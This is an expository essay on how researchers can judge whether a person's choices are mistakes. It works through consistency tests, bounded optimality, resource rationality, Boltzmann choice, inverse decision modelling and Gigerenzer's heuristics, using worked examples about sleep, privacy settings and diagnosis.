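Once the researcher has fixed the outcomes and the reward function, Mira can violate the rationality assumption. But she may have no reason to respect the restrictions he chose. Suppose she has a baby, starts to value sleep more, and goes to bed earlier. If he insists that her rewards stay the same, he has to count her earlier bedtime as an error. Or suppose she refuses to tell a lie that would get her the same thing as the truth. If he insists that only what she gets can matter, her honesty has no value, and she would be making a mistake if she gave up even a cent to be honest. Most of us would say his model is too simple.

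Amartya Sen argued in a 1993 article, *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that choices can't be consistent or inconsistent by themselves. Choosing videos and choosing sleep can't contradict each other the way two statements can. To tell whether choices conflict, we have to know what the person was trying to achieve.

Blume and Easley give an example similar to Sen's. A hungry but well-mannered dinner guest is offered three pieces of the main course and takes the medium one. If someone else has already taken the largest, he takes the small piece and leaves the medium one. No ranking of the pieces by themselves fits both choices, because he prefers medium to small in the first case and small to medium in the second. But he may want as much food as he can politely take, and by that standard he chose well both times. The same choices would be bad ones if he cared only about food.

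Mira's choices on her phone and laptop also look different depending on her aims. If she wants enough sleep, it was a mistake to watch on the phone and there was nothing wrong with her choice on the laptop. If she reviews phone apps for a living, she may have made no mistake at all. The inconsistency alone doesn't tell her which choice to change. She could remove it by watching on the laptop as well, which would make her perfectly consistent and even more tired. (The argument that inconsistent people can lose money through a series of trades has the same limitation, since it may give her a reason to change something but not to change one choice rather than the other.)

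John Broome's answer, in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, was that we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other.

In one of Broome's examples, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly, so his preferences form a circle. Maurice can defend them by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. On Broome's rule, this defence works if avoiding cowardice could justify a preference between the two outcomes. It would fail if they differed only in the order in which a travel agent had listed the trips.

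The rule also applies to Mira's devices. If the laptop's fan keeps her partner awake, watching on the laptop is a different outcome from watching on the phone, and her choices are consistent. If the devices differ only in the colour of their cases, the outcomes are the same and her choices are inconsistent. But the researcher can't learn from her choices that noise can justify a preference and colour can't. He has to make a judgement about reasons, which is normative whether or not he writes it into the model as a list of outcomes.

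A Humean might object that people can prefer whatever they like, so if Mira cares about the colour of the case, nobody can tell her she is wrong. Broome replies that someone who says this about every difference can't also insist on consistency. If any difference can justify a preference, Maurice can always say that his outcomes were different, so requiring consistency rules out nothing.

This seems right, but the researcher doesn't have to make the judgement himself. He could ask Mira beforehand which differences matter to her. If she says that an hour of videos is worth the same to her on either device, her choices conflict by her own account, and he hasn't had to say what she should care about. He does have to trust her answer, though, and she might discover that the device matters to her only when she is lying in bed with the phone.

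### Consistent self-harm

Someone can pass every test of consistency and still choose very badly. Suppose a subject in the Dutch experiment always puts all her points into the first account. Her choices maximise the number of points in that account, so her efficiency index is 1. But when she could have 50 points there or 100 in the other, she chooses an even chance of 50 points over an even chance of 100. Choi and colleagues call this hard to justify, and conclude that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for good decisions. Only 29 of the 1,182 subjects almost always put everything into the same account.

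To detect this kind of choice, they added a mirror image of each subject's 25 choices, with the accounts swapped, and calculated the index for all 50 choices. If a subject always puts everything in the first account, her mirrored choices put everything in the second. In the problem where she could get at most 50 points in the first account or 100 in the second, she spends her whole budget on 50 points when half of it would have bought 50 in the other account. The same is true of the mirrored choice, so the combined index is at most a half. The average over all subjects fell from 0.881 to 0.733, although part of this fall may come from unintentional mistakes, because adding choices can never raise the index.

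The mirror-image test requires more than consistency. It assumes that an account's label can't justify a preference when both accounts are equally likely to pay. This is an application of Broome's rule, though Choi and colleagues don't describe it that way. Few people would dispute the judgement, but a subject who believes one account is lucky hasn't contradicted herself.

The mirror-image test wouldn't help Mira if she watched videos until dawn every night, on every device, and lost her job and her health. Even if she hated every minute, her choices would fit a stable reward function in which videos are worth more than sleep, work and health. Observing her in a hundred more environments would only make a researcher more confident that this was her reward function.

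Even the anti-rational Mira, who always chooses the worst option, would pass, because a ranking turned upside down is still a ranking.

The generalised axiom does exclude some behaviour of this kind. A subject who always put all her points into whichever account gave her fewer would choose 50 points in the first account over 100 in the second, and later 50 in the second over 100 in the first. She would violate the axiom and score at most a half, but only because economists assume that people prefer more to less. If they allowed that she might want as few points as possible, her choices would be consistent, and they would have to say what is wrong with wanting that.

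## How do bounded-rationality frameworks define a standard that people can fail?

Theories of bounded rationality start from a goal and compare a person's choices with the best she could have done given her bounds (the limits of her time, memory, attention, information and ability to compute). Tests of consistency compare her choices only with one another. If the researcher states the goal and the bounds before he looks at her behaviour, he may find that she did worse than she could have.

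### When is a choice good enough?

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon objected that real people and firms have too little time and computing power to find the best option. He suggested that they satisfice, which means taking the first option they find that reaches a preset "aspiration level". In an example from *Rationality*, a shopper glances through a web shop with thousands of sneakers and soon finds a good-looking pair for £40. She is more likely to stop there if she expected to pay £80 than if she expected £40.

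A satisficer can fail by her own standard, either by passing over a pair that is good enough or by buying one that isn't. But her aspiration level may also be a bad one. Suppose each pair is worth between 0 and 100 to her, with every value equally likely, and looking at a pair costs her 2. If the last pair she saw is worth a, the next one has a probability of (100 − a)/100 of being better, and if it is better, it is better by (100 − a)/2 on average. One more look is worth exactly what it costs when

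(100 − a)²/200 = 2

so her best level is 80.

| Aspiration level | Pairs she looks at, on average | Average value of the pair she buys | Value minus cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

At 50 she is too easily pleased, and at 95 she is much too fussy.

Russell and Subramanian acknowledge in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that theorists could calculate the best level for some problems. They object that this work varied only the level, not the rest of the agent's design, so it gave no general account of how a bounded agent should decide. The shopper might do better to sort the shoes by price or ask a friend, but calculating the best level would not show this.

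### The best program for a machine

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard for artificial agents. A chess computer that examined every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it would run out of time and lose. So no chess program can meet the standard of perfect rationality.

An obvious repair, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971, is to say that an agent should maximise expected utility after taking the costs of deliberation into account. But working out which thoughts are worth having also takes thought. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) shows that this leads to an infinite regress. Let U be the utility of a policy and C the cost of evaluating it. An agent who tries to maximise U − C faces a new problem of perfect rationality, which has its own evaluation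 costs. If she subtracts those too, she faces another problem, and so on. Each new problem is typically harder than the last.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress because they don't ask the agent to do the optimising. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program l that makes

V(l, M, E)

as large as possible, where l must be one of the programs that her machine can run. The terms are:

- M is the machine, including its speed and memory.
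- E is a set of environments that the agent might face, with a probability for each.
- V is the average utility of what happens when M runs l in those environments.

The agent only has to run the best program, l. Someone else can calculate V and discover that l is best.

The standard covers only programs that the machine can run, so at least one of them meets it. Fix pairs the possibility of error with the condition that a person must be able to succeed. The standard satisfies this condition for a computer, because a designer can install whichever program is best. It may not do so for a person, who has no designer and whose brain may be able to run an excellent strategy that she has no way of finding.

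The best strategy can also be hard for anyone else to find. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't identify the best chess program for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. Still, a program that resigns on its first move is worse than the best one. We can often tell that someone has made a mistake without knowing the best strategy.

By this standard, a single bad move doesn't prove a mistake, because even the best program for a small computer will lose games. The mistake has to be in the program. Where Mira went wrong therefore depends on whether her impatience is part of the machine. Suppose, as before, that the extra hour gives her 6 units of enjoyment but takes away 10 through tiredness, and that at noon she could have chosen either a reminder or a lock. If her impatience is part of the machine, no program she can run will make her close the app at 22:00 unaided. She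 ends up at −4 with the reminder and at 0 with the lock, so her mistake was relying on a reminder at noon. If she could have resisted at 22:00, however, her impatience isn't part of the machine, and watching was a mistake.

### Reading the privacy settings

Finding the best program is easy in some simple cases. Russell and Subramanian consider an agent that has several decision procedures, each with a quality q and a running time t. If each unit of time lowers the value of the decision by c, the best program is the single procedure with the highest q − ct.

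Suppose someone installs an app and can read all its privacy settings, read half of them, or accept the default. Each minute she spends on this lowers her payoff by 1.

| Strategy | Benefit | Minutes | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all the settings | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Read half of them | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Accept the default | 6 | 1 | 5 |

She should accept the default. Reading half the settings would be a mistake that leaves her 4 worse off than accepting it, and reading them all would leave her 7 worse off, even though she would end up with the best settings. Both mistakes come from taking too much care, although people usually criticise users for being careless about privacy.

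The answer is different if delay does no harm until a deadline. Russell and Subramanian prove that, in that case, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the user is on a train and will lose her connection in eight minutes, but has nothing else to do until then, she should read half the settings.

The deadline may also be uncertain. Suppose her battery is equally likely to die at any moment in the next twelve minutes, and she gets nothing if she hasn't settled on anything by then. If she only accepts the default, she can expect 5.5, and if she goes straight to reading half the settings, she can expect 3.5. She does best to save the default first and then read half the settings in case there is time, which gives her 5.9 on average. Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that sorts letters by reading their addresses. It has to make some decision about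 each letter before the next one arrives, and it doesn't know exactly when that will be.

The benefits in the table are averages over the apps that the user might install. Perhaps the default is worth 7 in nine apps out of ten, but in the tenth it reveals her location to strangers and is worth −3. The average is still 6. If she accepts the default and has the tenth app, she is unlucky, but she has followed the best strategy. If she had read a news report about that app, accepting the default would no longer have been the best strategy, because she could have used one that treats that app differently.

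### The cost of thinking

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to the human mind under the name of resource rationality. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe it as maximising expected utility subject to the costs of computation and the limits of the mind. In symbols, a resource-rational person uses the mental strategy h that maximises

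E[U | h] − E[cost | h]

The first term is her expected utility from using h, and the second is the utility she can expect to lose by thinking. The researcher supplies the utilities, a set of strategies that a human mind can carry out, and the loss from thinking for each one, and the formula then determines the strategy.

A strategy can be a fixed rule, such as "accept the default", or it can adjust to what the person learns as she thinks. In the second case, researchers treat each step of thinking as a mental action. At every point she can take another step, which takes time or effort but may improve her choice, or stop and act. Ho and Griffiths describe a study in which people chose between three snacks while a camera tracked their eyes. In the model, each moment of looking at a snack is a noisy measurement of how much the person would like it. She gains little from precisely measuring a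 snack she is unlikely to choose, so she should look longer at the ones that seem good. People did look longer at the snacks they valued more.

By this standard, a biased strategy can be the right one. When people judge a risky option, they tend to concentrate on the most extreme possible outcomes, which biases their estimates. But if someone has time to imagine only a few outcomes, choosing them purely by probability will make her estimates very erratic, and concentrating on the extreme ones makes them steadier. So the bias is a mistake only if she had time to use a better strategy.

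*Rationality* uses the theory to defend people who fail to find the best privacy settings. They may be short of time, unwilling to make the effort, or convinced that they won't understand the options, but they are still "resource-rational" because they do the best they can with the resources they have. That may be true of many users, but it doesn't follow from their limited resources. In the table, the user who reads half the settings has the same resources as the one who accepts the default, but does worse with them. The claim that people are resource-rational is therefore a hypothesis about people, which could prove false when their choices are compared with the formula.

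Ho and Griffiths suggest that robots could change people's surroundings to help them make better use of limited resources. A designer could do the same for the app's user by rewriting the settings so that she could read them all in three minutes. If the benefit were still 10, reading everything would be worth 7 and would become the right thing to do.

### Searching a menu

Computational rationality, which Richard Lewis, Andrew Howes and Satinder Singh set out in 2014, is closely related. A researcher describes the fixed machinery of the mind, such as what the eyes take in at one glance and how quickly memories fade, and then calculates the best policy for a mind with that machinery. *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction* (Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, 2022) states the core assumption that users do what is best for them, given the limits of their minds and of their experience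 with the task.

*Rationality* illustrates this with someone looking for a command in a menu. The states are the commands she might be looking at, and her actions are decisions about where to look next. She gets a reward of, say, 100 for finding the command and loses 1 for each wrong command she looks at. A computer program, rather than the researcher, works out her strategy by trying different ways of looking, often millions of times, and gradually learning which earn the most. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* contrasts this with ACT-R, an older system for modelling the mind that encourages researchers to write the strategies by hand.

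Suppose a menu has twelve commands in three groups of four. If the user reads it from the top, she looks at 5.5 wrong commands on average and earns 94.5. If she can tell from the first command in a group whether her target is in that group, she can skip the groups where it isn't. She then looks at 2.5 wrong commands on average and earns 97.5. In a menu with the commands in random order, skipping wouldn't help her.

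A user who reads the grouped menu from the top loses 3, but whether this is a mistake depends on what she knows. On her first day with the software, she may not know that the menu has groups, and in computational rationality her inexperience is one of her limits. After a year of daily use, inexperience is a much weaker excuse.

The theory's supporters describe it in slightly different ways. Oulasvirta and his co-authors refer to what is best for users, whereas *Rationality* refers to what users believe is best for them. The difference matters when a user has had plenty of chances to notice the groups but still believes that the order is random. She does what she believes is best, so she makes no mistake by *Rationality*'s description, but she may well make one by Oulasvirta's, because her experience would have allowed her to do better.

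Researchers mostly use these models to explain and predict behaviour. For instance, *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the related idea of resource rationality to reading. If a prediction failed, researchers would usually revise the model, as in rational analysis. But someone with good independent evidence about users' limits could use the same calculation to show that the users were wasting time.

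### When noisy choice is the best choice

Ortega, Braun and their co-authors measure the cost of thinking by how far it moves a person away from what she would have done without it. They represent this by a default, P₀, which gives the probability that she would choose each option x before deliberating. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P. A bounded-rational person chooses the P that maximises

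Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/P₀(x)]

The first sum is her expected utility. The second is the divergence of P from the default, which is zero if she sticks to the default and grows as she moves away from it. The number β, which is positive here, determines how heavily that divergence is penalized. A smaller β means a larger penalty.

The logarithm comes from treating deliberation as a search in which a person inspects options at random until she finds an acceptable one. Ortega and colleagues want the effort assigned to a search to depend only on the chance that a random option is acceptable, to rise as that chance falls, and to be the same whether the search is done in stages or all at once. Halving the options three times leaves one in eight of them, so a search with a one-in-eight chance must take three times as much effort as one with an even chance. Apart from the choice of units,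 the negative logarithm of the chance is the only continuous measure that behaves this way.

The simplest case has two options with utilities of 1 and 0, and a default that gives each a probability of a half. Let p be the probability that the person chooses the better one. The quantity to maximise is then

p − (1/β)[p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

If p rises slightly, this changes at a rate of 1 − (1/β) ln[p/(1 − p)]. At the maximum the rate is zero, so

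p/(1 − p) = exp(β)

With β = 1, she should choose the better option with probability 0.73, and with β = 2, with probability 0.88. For any number of options, the same reasoning gives

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) · exp(βU(x))

This is the Boltzmann rule whenever the default treats all the options alike. A very large β again comes close to maximising expected utility, but as β approaches 0, she now follows the default.

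Researchers often treat Boltzmann choices as noisy attempts to pick the best option, but here the same probabilities describe someone who is doing everything right. So if we know only that a person's choices fit the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, we can't tell whether she is making a mistake in the 27% of choices where she takes the worse option.

Always taking the better option would count as a mistake. With β = 1, the best policy has a value of 0.62 after subtracting the penalty for deliberation. Tossing a coin has a value of 0.5, because it requires no deliberation, and always taking the better option has a value of 0.31. Ortega and colleagues accept that someone who always picked the most probable option would violate the model's limits.

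This sounds absurd if both options are in plain view, but it is more plausible if the person has to find them. Suppose she draws an option at random. If it is the better one, she keeps it. If it is the worse one, she keeps it with probability exp(−β) and otherwise puts it back and draws again. This gives exactly the Boltzmann probabilities. On average she needs 1.46 draws with β = 1, 1.76 with β = 2, and 2 if she insists on the better option. With thousands of options the differences can be very large, as when someone looks for the longest straw in a large pile. Ortega and colleagues recommend their theory for problems of that size, and think perfect rationality works well enough for small ones.

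Another odd consequence of the rule is that taking the worse option once doesn't violate it, because the rule gives every option some chance of being chosen unless the default excludes it. A person can fall short only in how often she takes the worse option. By this standard, Mira's choice on a single evening couldn't show that she made a mistake, but her choices over a year might.

The best policy also depends on the person's default. Suppose her default is to take the worse option nine times out of ten. With β = 1, the best policy is to take the better option only 23% of the time. Ortega and colleagues interpret the default as prior knowledge about which options are good, and in that case staying close to it makes sense. But if the default is only a bad habit, the formula makes having the habit a reason to continue it.

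Researchers also disagree about what the cost represents. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) treats it as the cost of acquiring information, while *Decision, Inference, and Information* mentions both the effort of deliberating and departure from a default policy. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), an earlier statement of the theory, bases the cost on thermodynamics, because information processing in any real decision-maker is a physical process. These costs can differ considerably. For example, a smoker can decide to quit with very little thought, but quitting is a large departure from their default.

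Ortega and colleagues suggest that a person may be trying to maximise U alone and run out of time. To an observer, she looks like someone who deliberately balanced U against the effort of thinking. She fell short of the goal she was pursuing, but she may have done as well as possible in the time she had. Anyone who calls her choice a mistake therefore has to specify whether they are judging it against her goal or against what she could achieve in that time.

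### Fixing the goal and inferring the shortfall

Jarrett and colleagues apply this kind of model to observed behaviour. Their method, inverse decision modelling, divides a model's unknown quantities into normative and descriptive ones. The researcher fixes the normative ones as the standard and infers the descriptive ones from what people do. He can therefore specify what a person should be aiming for and infer how she falls short of it, whereas ordinary IRL is used to infer what she wants.

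For example, he could fix Mira's rewards at 6 for the first extra hour of videos, 4 for the second, and −10 for the tiredness that each would cause. Suppose she counts anything in the future at some fraction k of its value. At 22:00 she kept watching, so 10k is at most 6. At 23:00 she stopped, so 10k is at least 4. He can conclude that k is between 0.4 and 0.6, and that her impatience led her to watch for an hour even though the tiredness outweighed the enjoyment.

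Jarrett and colleagues tested their method on a simulated doctor who has to decide whether a patient has a disease. Half of the patients have it. Each test is right 70% of the time and subtracts 1 point from the doctor's score. A correct diagnosis adds 10 points, a wrong one subtracts 36, and the doctor discounts later rewards by 5% a step. After two positive results the probability of disease is 84%, and after three it is 93%. Diagnosing the disease after two positives is worth 2.9 points on average, while continuing to test until positives outnumber negatives by three, or the reverse, is worth 3.2. A doctor who stops after two positives is therefore slightly too hasty.

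They simulated two doctors who tend to do this for different reasons. One overestimates how much the tests reveal, and the other interprets the tests correctly but decides on too little evidence. Ordinary IRL attributed the haste to the doctors' preferences. It inferred that the first doctor considered a wrong diagnosis only about 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good, and the second about 2.6 times, although the true figure was 3.6. When they fixed the rewards at their true values, their method identified both doctors as biased and distinguished their biases. This is encouraging, but the test favoured the method, because the simulated doctors had just the kinds of bias that the model allows for.

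Jarrett and colleagues also studied records of 1,737 patients from a research project on Alzheimer's disease. They set the cost of a brain scan at 1 and the reward for becoming more than 90% certain of a patient's condition at 2.5. On these assumptions, doctors seemed less optimistic when diagnosing women, patients over 75, and patients with a particular genetic risk factor. They call this an "as-if" interpretation and don't claim that it describes what goes on in a doctor's head.

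The researchers chose the rewards of 1 and 2.5 that make it possible for a doctor to be wrong. A doctor who skips a scan because the patient is terrified of the machine may look biased only because this standard gives no weight to the patient's fear. Fixing a goal in advance prevents researchers from changing it to fit what people do, but they may still have chosen the wrong goal.

### What the researcher has to settle first

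In all these frameworks, the verdict on someone's behaviour depends on four inputs. The user who accepted the default was right to do so at a cost of 1 per minute, but changing any of the inputs could make her wrong.

- **The goal.** If she is a journalist who has to protect her sources, the benefits might be ten times as large. Reading all the settings would then be worth 88, compared with 59 for accepting the default.
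- **The strategies.** Suppose she could have asked a friend who knows the app, which would have taken two minutes and had a benefit of 9. That would be worth 7, so accepting the default would be a mistake.
- **The costs.** These include the price of a minute and, in Ortega and colleagues' theory, the default and the value of β.
- **The environment.** If she mostly installs free torch apps, and the default is worth −3 in six of every ten and 7 in the rest, it is worth only 1 on average, or 0 after the minute it takes. Reading half the settings would then be right, provided that it still has a benefit of 7.

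The researcher needs evidence for each input that doesn't come from the behaviour he is judging. He might measure how fast she reads, ask what she cares about, and survey the apps on her phone. If he infers the inputs from the fact that she accepted the default, he can always find some that make her choice rational, for instance by counting only the strategy she used as available.

The mathematics doesn't determine the goal. Russell and Subramanian regard the utility function as external to the agent, because it defines the problem the agent's designer wants to solve. When the agent is a person, someone still has to decide whose goal to use.

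### Judging rules by their results

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks we should stop looking for the best strategy. He and his colleagues study heuristics, or simple rules of thumb, and call a heuristic ecologically rational if it succeeds in the environment where people use it.

One of these rules is to assume that if you recognise only one of two things, it is the bigger one. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students in Chicago and in Germany whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62% of the Chicago students and all of the Germans correctly answered San Diego. The Chicago students knew both cities, whereas many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego. Large cities tend to be better known than small ones, so the Germans' ignorance helped them. The same rule would not help anyone guess which of the two cities gets more rain.

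Resource rationality usually explains heuristics as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy. Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated one even when thinking takes no effort. A complicated rule has more quantities to estimate, and someone with little experience will estimate many of them badly. If he is right, we shouldn't assume that a person who thinks for longer will get a better answer. The table of privacy settings is based on that assumption, since the benefit rises with every minute of reading.

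People can fail by Gigerenzer's standard too, because a rule that works in one place may do badly in another. Accepting the default is probably sensible in an app from your hospital and unwise in a free game whose maker sells data. But his standard is more forgiving than bounded optimality. A shopper with an aspiration level of 75 averages 79.5, while one with the best level averages 80. The first shopper isn't bounded-optimal, but it would be pedantic to call her level a mistake, and Gigerenzer has no reason to.

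A researcher who uses this standard therefore doesn't need a complete list of strategies or an exact penalty for thinking. He still has to choose an environment and decide what counts as success. The German students succeeded at naming the larger city, but if the aim had been to learn something about America, they might have done better to look the cities up. And if a person uses the same rule for every app, the researcher has to decide how much weight to give hospitals and games. This is much like Russell and Subramanian's averaging over environments, except that he compares a handful of simple rules and doesn't insist on the best.

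People may not have been able to acquire the right strategies. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that resource rationality and Gigerenzer's approach both rely on evolution having fitted people's strategies to their surroundings. It offers a proof that the problem evolution would have had to solve is intractable (roughly, that no procedure could solve every case of it in a reasonable time). Evolution may still have done well in the cases our ancestors faced, but the result is a reason not to presume that people use the best strategies open to them. It doesn't undermine the standard, because a shopper who settles for any pair worth 50 still loses 9 compared with the best level, whatever led her to settle at that level.

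## Does choosing the bounds afterwards bring the problem back?

Critics object that limits on time, memory and attention are free parameters, numbers that a modeller can adjust until the model fits. If the modeller chooses them after seeing what someone did, he seems to have the same freedom as a researcher who picks a reward function to fit that person's behaviour. How serious this problem is depends on which numbers he may adjust.

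### One price for every minute

The user with the privacy settings could read them all (a benefit of 10 for 12 minutes), read half of them (7 for 6 minutes) or accept the default (6 for 1 minute). Suppose the researcher doesn't know what a minute costs her and calls the cost c. The strategies are then worth 10 − 12c, 7 − 6c and 6 − c, so:

- Reading everything beats accepting the default if c is less than 4/11, or about 0.36.
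- Reading half beats accepting the default only if c is less than 0.2.
- Reading half beats reading everything only if c is more than 0.5.

Reading half is never the best strategy, because the cost would have to be both below 0.2 and above 0.5. She would do better to read everything for five apps out of eleven and accept the default for the other six. This also takes 6 minutes per app on average, but the average benefit is about 7.8 instead of 7.

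A researcher who may choose c can therefore defend two of the three strategies. If she reads half the settings, either she made a mistake or one of the researcher's other numbers is wrong. Defending either of the other two strategies still limits the values of c he can use. If she reads everything, a minute costs her at most 4/11. If she then pays 1 to skip a two-minute queue, a minute costs her at least 1/2. He can accept both figures only if he thinks queueing is more unpleasant than reading privacy settings, which is possible but needs some evidence.

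### A separate cost for every strategy

The researcher has much more freedom if he may give each strategy its own penalty. When she reads half the settings, he can say that the penalty is 0.5 for this, 2 for accepting the default, because it makes her feel careless, and 8 for reading everything. Reading half is then worth 6.5, accepting the default 4, and reading everything 2. He could defend any other choice just as easily. This is like the earlier trick of rewarding her for whatever she did, except that he now penalizes the options she didn't choose.

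It is sometimes reasonable, though, to assume that the effort per minute changes, because people get tired. Suppose we subtract 0.5 for the effort of reading for one minute, 1 for six minutes and 6 for twelve. Reading half is then best, at 6 compared with 5.5 for the default and 4 for reading everything. The researcher can find out whether she tires this quickly by watching her read something else.

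He can also test her choices without knowing the costs, as long as they are the same in every app. Suppose she reads every setting in a torch app, where the benefits are those above, and accepts the default in her banking app, where every benefit is ten times as large. Her first choice implies that reading everything costs her at most 4 more than accepting the default. Her second implies that it costs at least 40 more, so no costs fit both choices.

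We reach the same conclusion if we imagine that she had swapped her strategies. She would have gone to as much trouble in total, but her benefits would have added up to 106 instead of 70, so the comparison doesn't depend on how bad the trouble is for her.

The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved a general result of this kind in 2015. In their model, people decide how much to find out before they choose. The researcher doesn't know what finding out costs them, but can still check whether any cost would fit their behaviour. Some cost fits if and only if people make the best use of what they have found out and no swap like the one above, between two decisions or around a longer chain of them, would increase the total benefit.

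So the user can still be making an error even if we don't know how much effort reading the settings takes. But someone determined to defend the user can say that the banking app has smaller print, so its settings take more effort to read. He is then changing the assumed effort from one situation to another, just as one can always keep claiming that a reward function is stable by finding a new difference between a phone and a laptop.

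### Caring less or choosing less carefully

In the Boltzmann model, a researcher can offset a change in the person's assumed goals with a change in her assumed limits. The probability that she picks an option depends on its utility multiplied by β, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves the probability unchanged. The walker takes her umbrella 73% of the time whether the utilities are 5 and 4 with a β of 1, or 10 and 8 with a β of 0.5. The same choices could therefore come from someone who cares a good deal about the outcome but chooses carelessly, or from someone who cares half as much but chooses more carefully.

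Either way, she ranks her options in the same order. But β may differ between situations, and then the researcher can't tell how strong her preferences are.

Suppose the walker chooses tomato soup over leek soup 88% of the time. If β is 1 at lunch as well, the difference between the soups matters twice as much to her as the difference between taking the umbrella and leaving it. If β can vary, perhaps she cares equally about both choices but has less time to think in the morning. She might even care more about the umbrella.

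The researcher can separate her preferences from her carelessness by collecting a second set of choices, in which he offers her money to take the leek soup. If she chooses each soup half the time when the leek comes with 40 cents, then she values the tomato soup 40 cents more than the leek, whatever β is. (This assumes that she wants the money and doesn't feel insulted by the offer.) He can then work out β from how often she chose tomato without the payment.

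### Just-so stories

Psychologists had argued about this freedom for years before designers of AI systems took an interest in it. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, criticise theories on which the mind handles uncertainty almost optimally. According to these theories, people combine what they already expected (the prior) with noisy evidence from their senses as probability theory recommends, then choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Bowers and Davis complain that modellers can adjust the prior, the treatment of the evidence and the utilities after seeing the data. They say that if the data had come out differently, someone would have built a different model and still concluded that people are nearly optimal.

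One of their examples is that things seem to move more slowly when we see them poorly, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002, Weiss and colleagues explained this by supposing that people expect most things to move slowly, and rely more on this expectation, or prior, when they can't see well. They admitted that they had no direct evidence for the prior. Other researchers later found that people often overestimate the speed of fast objects that they see poorly. Two supporters of the theory replied that the model could fit such results too, if the prior increased at high speeds.

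Bowers and Davis have a similar complaint about a theory of how people recognise written words. At first, the theory based each word's prior on how common the word is. But people also recognise a word faster if they learned it young, and the theory's author suggested that the prior could include this too. He later changed how the model represents letters, because the original version couldn't explain why briefly seeing "talbe" helps people to recognise "table". Bowers and Davis accept that there is nothing wrong with improving a model like this, but they object to the claim that the model's behaviour follows entirely from the requirement to make the best decisions.

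In football, the modeller adjusted the assumption about what goalkeepers want. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested in 2009 that a goalkeeper wants to look as if he is trying, and feels worse about conceding a goal if he stood still. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable. But if goalkeepers had stood still, a modeller would have said that they were trying to save as many penalties as possible, and standing still would have counted as optimal too.

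A just-so story is a hypothesis that nobody has tested yet, so the story about goalkeepers could still be true. Someone could test it by watching goalkeepers in training. If they jump to avoid embarrassment, they should jump less often there, because there is no crowd.

The critics' point about noise is their most awkward one for bounded rationality. The theories they discuss require only that people make nearly the best decisions they can with the information their senses provide. Bowers and Davis point out that this puts no limit, in principle, on how badly designed the senses can be. If someone performs poorly, a modeller can always say that they made perfect use of poor information from their eyes.

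In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply that Bowers and Davis misdescribe how researchers use these models and don't compare the approach with specific alternatives. Asking for that comparison is fair if the question is which approach psychologists should use. It helps less in deciding whether somebody made a mistake, because even the best available model may be too flexible to show that anyone did.

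In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love object to explaining behaviour from rational principles alone, without looking at how the mind works. They call their preferred approach "Enlightenment", which *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011) describes as combining rational principles with facts about mental mechanisms. This approach also helps anyone who wants a standard that people can fail. A researcher who knows from other evidence how quickly memories fade can't decide how quickly Mira's faded by looking at whether she did well.

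### Whose goals did evolution serve?

A modeller can also choose the environment afterwards. If a habit does badly today, he can say it was the best strategy in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that one could in theory redefine many biases as optimal this way. But they think doing so would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is "certainly not the case".

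A strong appetite for sugar may have helped people survive and have children when food was scarce. That may explain where the appetite came from, but it doesn't defend a man with diabetes who eats a whole cake and wishes he hadn't, because the purpose the appetite once served was never his. To justify what he did, one would have to show that following the appetite serves his own goals in the place where he lives now.

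The objection doesn't apply to every use of bounded rationality. In the privacy example, the benefits are the user's own, and the apps are the ones she actually installs.

### Measuring the limits first

Supporters of bounded rationality can answer the critics by measuring people's limits separately and fixing them before making a prediction. Andrew Howes, Richard Lewis and Alonso Vera argued for something close to this in a 2009 article about dual tasks, in which people respond to two signals that come in quick succession. Theories of how the mind handles such tasks had become flexible enough to fit almost any data, because theorists could choose the strategy as well as the limits. Howes and his co-authors instead worked out which strategy would earn the most, given limits such as the variability in people's own responses.

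Even with the limits fixed, many choices still count as mistakes. Suppose a faint pattern appears in three trials out of four, and a participant has to say each time whether it was there. If her eyesight is too poor to see it, she should say yes every time, and she will be right in 75% of trials. If she instead says yes at random in three trials out of four, to match the odds, she will be right in only 62.5%. Her poor eyesight doesn't excuse this, because she doesn't need to see anything to say yes every time.

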